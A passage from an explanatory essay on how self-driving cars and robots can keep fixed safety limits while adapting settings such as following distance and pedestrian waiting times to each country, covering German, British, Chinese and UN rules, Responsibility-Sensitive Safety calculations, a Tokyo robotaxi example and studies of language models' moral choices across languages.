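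The robotaxi could adopt the city's one-second gap, which is slightly longer than its own 0.8-second minimum, although the human drivers around it are relying on nobody braking hard. In a city where people leave half a second, it should keep to 0.8 seconds even if other cars overtake it. That minimum depends on the brakes, the road surface and the software's reaction time, not on what people in the country think.

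Reciprocity helps to justify following local custom above the minimum. Drivers who accept short gaps behind them also leave short gaps in front, so the same people bear the risk and get the benefit of denser traffic. Motorcyclists bear more of the risk, because being hit from behind is far more dangerous for them than for people in a car. The robotaxi should therefore leave motorcycles more room, even where local drivers don't.

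A machine that automatically copied local drivers would miss all this. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that if it had learned on a crowded New York pavement, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people.

### What the law already fixes

Germany has the most specific rules on crash dilemmas. Rule 9 of the ethics commission's 2017 report strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The commission also opposed offsetting victims against one another, which means sacrificing some people to save others. But it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, and its members couldn't agree on a consistent way to reconcile the two positions.

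Parliament put part of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it has to choose between harming one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree added that the vehicle must not prioritise its occupants over people outside it, after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

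The Act forbids German cars to act on the preferences for status, sex, fitness and age. It contains no general ban on offsetting and no duty to save the greater number, so it leaves open what a car should do when swerving would kill one person instead of five. Section 1e may not settle the case of someone crossing on red either, because crossing on red is something a person does and arguably not a personal characteristic. A company seeking approval elsewhere in the European Union should check the annexes of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs fully automated vehicles, before assuming that Germany is an exception.

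Britain's Automated Vehicles Act doesn't mention victims' characteristics. It uses the standard of the careful and competent driver, which British courts already know because driving below it is an offence. Under this standard, a company can't defend a car that follows too closely by saying that most motorway drivers do the same. But careful drivers can differ about how firmly to merge, and the Act leaves such details to the principles and to the authorities that apply them.

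China published its first legally binding safety standard for highly automated driving on 4 August 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on test sites and on roads. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, 2026). An earlier draft required vehicles to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to EVMagz.

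Chinese officials have also given the United Nations a detailed method for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic law. The regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs summarises it in *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). The method divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 criteria, and it starts from the principle that automated vehicles should follow the same rules as human drivers in the country where they operate. On this view, a Chinese car abroad would obey the host country's law, though the law seldom specifies how long to wait for a hesitant pedestrian.

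The UN rules will matter most to a company that wants to sell one car in many countries. The UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, with identical requirements under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. Each country in that agreement may adopt, adapt or ignore the rules, and the American law firm Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy them into law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

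The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July. It becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The UN approach sets goals and requires the manufacturer to prove it has met them. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must comply with traffic laws. Under the draft that Sidley quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance limits, so it doesn't specify whether a car should follow 0.8 seconds or two seconds behind the one ahead.

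A guidance document still in preparation may help. In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, "accounting for national specificities", as GlobalAutoRegs reports. A company could then argue that a careful driver in Mumbai edges forward at a junction where one in Copenhagen would wait, but not that Mumbai's crash rate is good enough. Britain also proposed clarifying that the requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably still lets a car do normal things that force others to adjust their speed, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), though what counts as unreasonable in a jam will still depend on the traffic conditions.

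| | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No weighing of lives by personal characteristics, and no priority for occupants over people outside | Whether to swerve towards fewer people, how to treat illegal crossing |
| Britain | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | How such a driver would act in each situation |
| China | Binding safety requirements from July 2027 | How courteous or assertive to be where traffic law is silent |
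| United Nations | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver, obedience to local traffic law | Numerical settings, and how far national driving habits count |

The British and UN provisions and the Chinese draft all compare the machine with a good driver, so a company can't excuse its machine's driving by saying that it matches the local average. None of the German, British or UN provisions described here makes a majority preference about whom to spare a reason to favour one person over another. Of these three, only German law clearly forbids ranking people by status, so elsewhere a company may have to decide for itself not to do so. The law leaves the most room for national differences in following distance, which is also where a company has the best reason to adapt to them.

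## Writing one specification with local settings, and testing it

A company that runs its cars in ten countries will find it easier to write one specification, and mark the few entries that may differ between countries, than to write ten. With ten, an engineer who found a mistake in one would have to look for it in the other nine. The shared specification also has to limit how far a local office can change each marked entry.

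### Four kinds of entry

Fixed limits apply in every country. For example, the car brakes for anyone in its path, regardless of status, sex or ethnicity. Local traffic laws, such as speed limits and which side of the road to drive on, rank below these limits, and the company replaces the whole set when it enters a country. Numerical settings, such as how long to wait for a hesitant pedestrian, may vary within a stated range. Signals to people, including lights, symbols and spoken messages, can vary most freely, as long as people in the country understand them.

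Lower entries in this order can't override higher ones. If a country's law required something that a fixed limit forbids, the company should stay out of that country rather than make an exception.

The entry for a numerical setting should include more than the number. One for zebra crossings in Tokyo might read:

- Time to wait for a pedestrian who has not moved: 6.3 seconds
- Range for any country: 4 to 10 seconds
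- Evidence: Japanese participants' waits in a virtual-street experiment, until counts from Tokyo crossings are available
- Approver: a safety manager outside the launch team
- Review date: twelve months after launch

The range stops a manager under pressure to shorten journeys from entering two seconds. The review date is there because pedestrians may behave differently once they are used to the cars.

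### Ranked rules

The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues used on nuTonomy's cars are one way to make higher entries override lower ones. The software compares how badly each possible manoeuvre breaks the top rule, and uses the next rule only to break ties. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Its rules, from highest to lowest, are to leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space, to stay on its own side of the line and to avoid delay.

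| Manoeuvre | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 m | 4 s | 2 s |
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 s | 90 s |

Squeezing past breaks the top rule and crossing the line breaks the second, so the car stays behind. It would stay behind even if the delay were an hour, because under a strict ranking even a tiny breach of one rule outweighs any breach of the rules below it.

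Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a similar case to 18 experts on automated vehicles, none of whom is listed as working in Japan. The cyclist was riding at half the car's speed, double yellow lines prohibited crossing, and the oncoming lane was empty. The experts consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the traffic rule when obeying it would defeat other important aims. A specification can include that flexibility as an exception, such as letting the car cross the line when it can see 150 metres of empty road. But a company can't grant itself permission to break traffic law, and police in some countries may punish violations that police elsewhere tolerate.

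Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook leave its earlier constraints intact. For example, a local office can add a rule with the lowest priority without changing any choice that the rules above it already determine.

### The safe following distance

A ranking determines which rule takes priority, but each rule still needs numbers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a way to calculate them. The three researchers work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

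In a later paper, *Vision Zero* (2018), they explain why a simpler measure fails. Emergency-braking systems typically act when the car would hit the one ahead within a second or two if both kept their present speeds. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the one ahead at 9.99, a gap of three centimetres passes this test. RSS instead requires enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes:

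$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \dfrac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \dfrac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating at up to $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_f$ at most. With $a = 0$ and equal speeds, this is the formula used earlier for dense traffic.

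When the gap falls below $d$, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it does, and the front car never brakes harder than $b_f$, the rear car can't hit it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports this with a formal proof and tests the rule in simulation. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) notes that although RSS should stop a car from causing an accident, other drivers can still crash into it.

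Two made-up sets of values show how much the settings matter. Both cars in the example are travelling at 50 km/h.

| | Roomy | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, $\rho$ | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration while responding, $a$ | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Robotaxi's braking, $b$ | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's hardest braking, $b_f$ | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Smallest safe gap | 22.8 m | 12.3 m |
| The same gap in seconds | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |
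| Cars per hour in a full lane | 1,800 | 2,900 |

The roomy settings add 10.6 metres to the gap. If every car were five metres long and used these settings, a full lane would carry 38% fewer cars than with the dense settings. The loss is much smaller while robotaxis are rare. Where human drivers leave a one-second gap, a lane carries about 2,650 cars an hour. Robotaxis with the roomy settings would reduce that by about 2% if they made up 5% of the traffic, and by about 19% if they made up half. These figures leave out the effect of cars that move into the larger gaps and make the robotaxis brake.

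The two sets differ only in what the robotaxi itself will do, so each is safe if the car keeps to it. Braking at 6 m/s² is also realistic. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the same figure, after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, in a model driver taken from a UN regulation. But harder braking gives a driver following closely less time to react, so a company should measure local following distances before choosing it.

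Changing $b_f$ is riskier, because it is an assumption about how hard other drivers will brake. With the dense settings and $b_f$ lowered to 6, the required gap shrinks to 8.2 metres. If the car in front then brakes at 8 instead, the robotaxi may hit it at about 25 km/h. Some assumption is unavoidable, though. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car prepared for the hardest braking physically possible would always have to leave enough room for a race car. The paper says that such assumptions set the "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

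The engineering association IEEE extended this approach to other situations in its standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It doesn't fix the numbers, so two companies can follow it and still leave different gaps. A regulator can use it as a list of values to ask for.

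### Who sets the values

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for its RSS software, calls its values "only suggestions and open for discussion". Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* invites car makers, regulators and the general public to join that discussion, but the invitation doesn't settle who chooses the values. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, the values depend on traffic law, regional customs and the vehicle's specification, each of which suggests a different decision-maker.

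Engineers should measure the car's response time and its braking on wet and dry roads, and repeat the measurements for each new vehicle. Toyota (2026) and Waymo plan to start testing a fleet of self-driving Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027 and later take them to Britain, so a setting that suited Waymo's earlier cars may not suit these. A regulator should approve the value assumed for other drivers' braking and the range for each setting, because people outside the car can be hurt if these are wrong. The local team can then choose values within the range, using recordings from its own streets. Surveys of bystanders can show whether a setting frightens people, but not whether it is safe.

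A country may also be the wrong unit for local settings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that maps built from many cars' recordings could help regulators set rules for each road. Settings for an expressway and a back street in the same part of Tokyo probably need to differ more than settings for two expressways in different countries.

The setting for how the car divides risk between itself and others probably should not vary by country, because people in eight countries largely agreed on it. In the simulations in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the car programmed to consider everyone's risk took on only 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

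### Taking a robotaxi to Tokyo

Waymo plans to carry its first passengers in Tokyo without a driver in 2027, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. The date depends on official approval and test results, and the fleet should eventually reach about 100 cars. Nihon Kotsu's staff first drove the cars manually in seven central wards, as The Robot Report described, and have since supervised while the software drives. The software also trains in simulation, and Waymo says each move goes through a safety check first. A separate check like this is well suited to enforcing fixed limits, because it can block a manoeuvre however the software learned it.

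Waymo has not announced which settings it is changing. A company in its position could divide five behaviours like this:

| Behaviour | Fixed | Local | Go back or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrians | Brake for anyone in the way | Waiting time, predicted walking speed | Too many people with priority let the car go first |
| Merging | Smallest safe gap, no forcing others to brake hard | When to signal and edge forward | Others brake hard more often than for human taxi drivers |
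| Passing cyclists | Smallest clearance at each speed | Where to expect cyclists | The car passes anyone too closely |
| Stopping after a fault | Check for people before moving, limit how many cars one command can reach | Stopping places, emergency contacts, spoken messages | A stopped car delays an ambulance or fire engine |
| Crash dilemmas | Brake, ignore personal features | Nothing | Changing a victim's age or status changes the manoeuvre |

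The waiting time at crossings should be a local setting because it depends on what pedestrians do. If the American setting were four seconds, about 70% of the Japanese participants in the virtual-street experiment would typically still have been on the kerb when the car drove off. The company can use simulation to check whether a longer wait blocks the junction behind the car. It can then try both settings at the same crossings, with a supervisor in the car, and count how many pedestrians with priority let the car go first.

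Before the trial starts, when nobody is yet attached to the new setting, the company should write down what would make it return to the old one. Suppose 8% of these pedestrians let the car go first under the old setting. The company could agree to drop the new setting if the share exceeds 10% in 1,000 encounters. It would then drop the setting about 1% of the time if the true share were still 8%, and about 97% of the time if it had risen to 12%. A rule like this suits small annoyances. After an injury, or a near miss that could have killed someone, the company should return to the old setting at once and investigate.

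A merging test has to include drivers who react to the car. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the other road users followed set paths whatever the car did. That works for comparing risks, but not for learning whether a Tokyo driver will make room. The company can record how human taxi drivers merge at the same junctions, build simulated drivers from those recordings, and check the results under supervision.

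The minimum clearance for passing a cyclist should be the same everywhere, because cyclists are as easily hurt in Tokyo as in San Francisco and the time saved by passing closely goes to the car's passengers. If Japanese law requires more clearance, the car should leave more. Predictions of where cyclists will appear should be set locally, because many cyclists in Tokyo ride on the pavement and rejoin the road. Simulated cyclists who swerve round parked vans would test both the clearance and the predictions.

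A bystander survey can then show whether a legal and physically safe pass still alarms people. At one spot, interviewers could stop some cyclists shortly after a robotaxi passes them and others shortly after an ordinary taxi does, and ask whether the car left enough room. Comparing the two groups removes much of the effect of national differences in how people answer surveys. With 400 cyclists in each group and about 30% complaining, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points. The same method works for pedestrians at crossings and for drivers whom the car lets in or holds up at a junction.

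The rule for stopping after a fault should be mostly the same in every city, since the failures in San Francisco and Wuhan could have happened anywhere. In simulation, engineers can disconnect a car from its servers, block its cameras and place a person under its bumper. They can then repeat the safer tests on a closed track with a dummy. Tokyo needs its own settings for where a car can pull over, whom it should call and what it should tell people nearby. The company can check the stopping places on supervised drives, and it should rehearse with the city's fire and ambulance crews, who may need to move a car with nobody in it. It should also ask passers-by whether they understood the car's message.

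Crash dilemmas need no local setting, so Japan's low score for sparing more lives on the Moral Machine website should have no effect on the car. To check for bias, testers can run the same simulated emergency twice, once with a young pedestrian and once with an old one, and compare the car's path. Both pedestrians should have the same size and movements, because a car may properly allow more room for someone who moves unpredictably. Testers can repeat the comparison with one pedestrian in a business suit and the other in ragged clothes. They can't safely create such emergencies on a supervised drive, but they can replay its recordings with the pedestrians swapped. Any difference that remains should block the release, even if a survey shows that people like the difference.

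### Machines run by language models

An engineer can look up a robotaxi's waiting time, but a robot run by a language model may have no such number. Its behaviour may change with the language people speak to it or the country named in its instructions, without anyone deciding that it should.

Early studies tested chatbots on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) gave up to 50,000 of them in English to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models, like people, favoured saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often stronger than people's. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people, though its explanations often gave fewer deaths as the reason.

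Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave language models 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages. They started with 12 models and dropped five that mostly refused or gave unusable answers. The other seven had different preferences from human visitors to the Moral Machine website, and their preferences also changed from one language to another. In Arabic, 38% of sessions failed, compared with 1% in English. The comparison with human culture was rough, since the researchers assigned each language to one of the Moral Machine's three clusters. For example, they assigned Spanish to the Southern cluster, although people speak it in Spain as well as Mexico.

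All these models are obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would choose. But the results did show that changing the language can change a model's choice, and that problem is still worth testing for.

Ng and Kasneci tested for it in 2026, in the study that asked language models whom a robot should help first. Each of the nine scenarios offered a choice between a larger and a smaller group, a younger and an older person, or people of higher and lower status. In one, a robot can offer a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. They put each scenario to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of prompt and repeated each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

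Kendall's tau measures how closely each model's ranking of the countries matches the Moral Machine's. It is the number of pairs of countries in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if every pair is right and about 0 if a model guesses. The overall tau was 0.086, so out of 864 pairs the models got only about 74 more right than wrong. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315.

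In just over half the cases, a model gave the same answer all 100 times. GPT-4o did not distinguish between the countries in 83% of cases about larger and smaller groups. For questions about status in the United States, DeepSeek R1 favoured the person of higher status 3% of the time and Gemini 90%. Switching supplier would therefore have changed how an American hospital's robot treated poor patients far more than the national differences in the Moral Machine could justify.

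Overall, tau was 0.051 whether or not the prompt named the country. Also asking models to reason step by step lowered it to −0.079. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.319, but the researchers had written the examples to match the Moral Machine's results, so some of the gain must come from models following the examples. Tracking improved for age and status but got worse for group size.

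A high score is not always good. A robot that favoured chief executives more strongly in Mexico than in Japan would match the national data, but no robot should favour them in either country. Ng and Kasneci say that their audit describes models, not how robots should behave, and that rights and anti-discrimination law may require the same rule everywhere.

### From a national average to a stereotype

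A model can also rank countries correctly while exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose a robot always helps the larger group in the United States and always helps the smaller group in Japan. The ranking is right, but the gap between the two countries is 100 percentage points, compared with seven in the Moral Machine (76% against 69%), and in Japan the robot does the opposite of what most Japanese visitors chose.

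Ng and Kasneci separately counted the cases where the model allowed for a country's weaker preference but went so far that it mostly chose the opposite option. This happened in 27% of the Japanese cases, 18% of the Chinese ones, and 8% of the American and Mexican ones. The models may have picked up the idea that East Asians care less about numbers or defer to the old, and applied it as if it described all of them.

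Copying the percentages exactly would not solve the problem, because a robot that did so in Japan would leave the larger group waiting in 31 of every 100 identical emergencies, with no reason to give them. Even the right average would not tell the robot anything about the person in front of it. An elderly woman in Mexico City may speak Spanish without agreeing that the young should come first.

Writing the local settings down is safer than letting the model infer them from a country's name. A hospital could tell its robot to treat the most urgent case first, to address elderly patients formally and to call a nurse when two patients need help at once. Only the form of address would be a local setting, and the other two instructions would be the same everywhere.

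Testers can then check that nothing else changes. Ng and Kasneci always paired Japanese with Japan and Spanish with Mexico, so their results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country. A fuller test would combine each of the four languages with each of the four countries, making 16 versions of a scenario, including one where a tourist asks for help in English in a Tokyo hospital. Where a fixed rule decides, the robot should choose the same person in all 16. With 100 repetitions of each version, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about ten percentage points, so detecting smaller shifts takes more repetitions.

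The test should also switch the order of the options. Ng and Kasneci always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first. They checked whether this mattered by subtracting the same amount from every country's figures. That necessarily leaves the countries in almost exactly the same order, so the check couldn't have revealed a model that favours the first option more in Japanese than in Spanish.

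### Asking the public about one set of rules

Companies that make chatbots have started to ask people in several countries what rules the chatbots should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. It resembles a specification with local settings, because some of its rules bind everyone and others are defaults that developers or users can change. In August 2025 the company published *Collective alignment*, a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with the answers that best fit the Model Spec, and the two largely agreed. The company revised some passages where they differed and declined to make some other changes.

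That is encouraging for anyone who wants one set of rules, but the survey was too small to show where countries differ. A thousand people spread evenly over 20 countries would be 50 in each, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. People can also agree on most answers while disagreeing strongly about a few, and a company might need local defaults for those few.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to hear evidence about chatbots and discuss it before answering questions. With an average of nearly 400 people per country, the margin of error for each country is about five percentage points. Majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as people knew about it. A company could write that condition into its rules for all four countries,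 but it would still have to ask people in Japan or Nigeria before assuming they agree.
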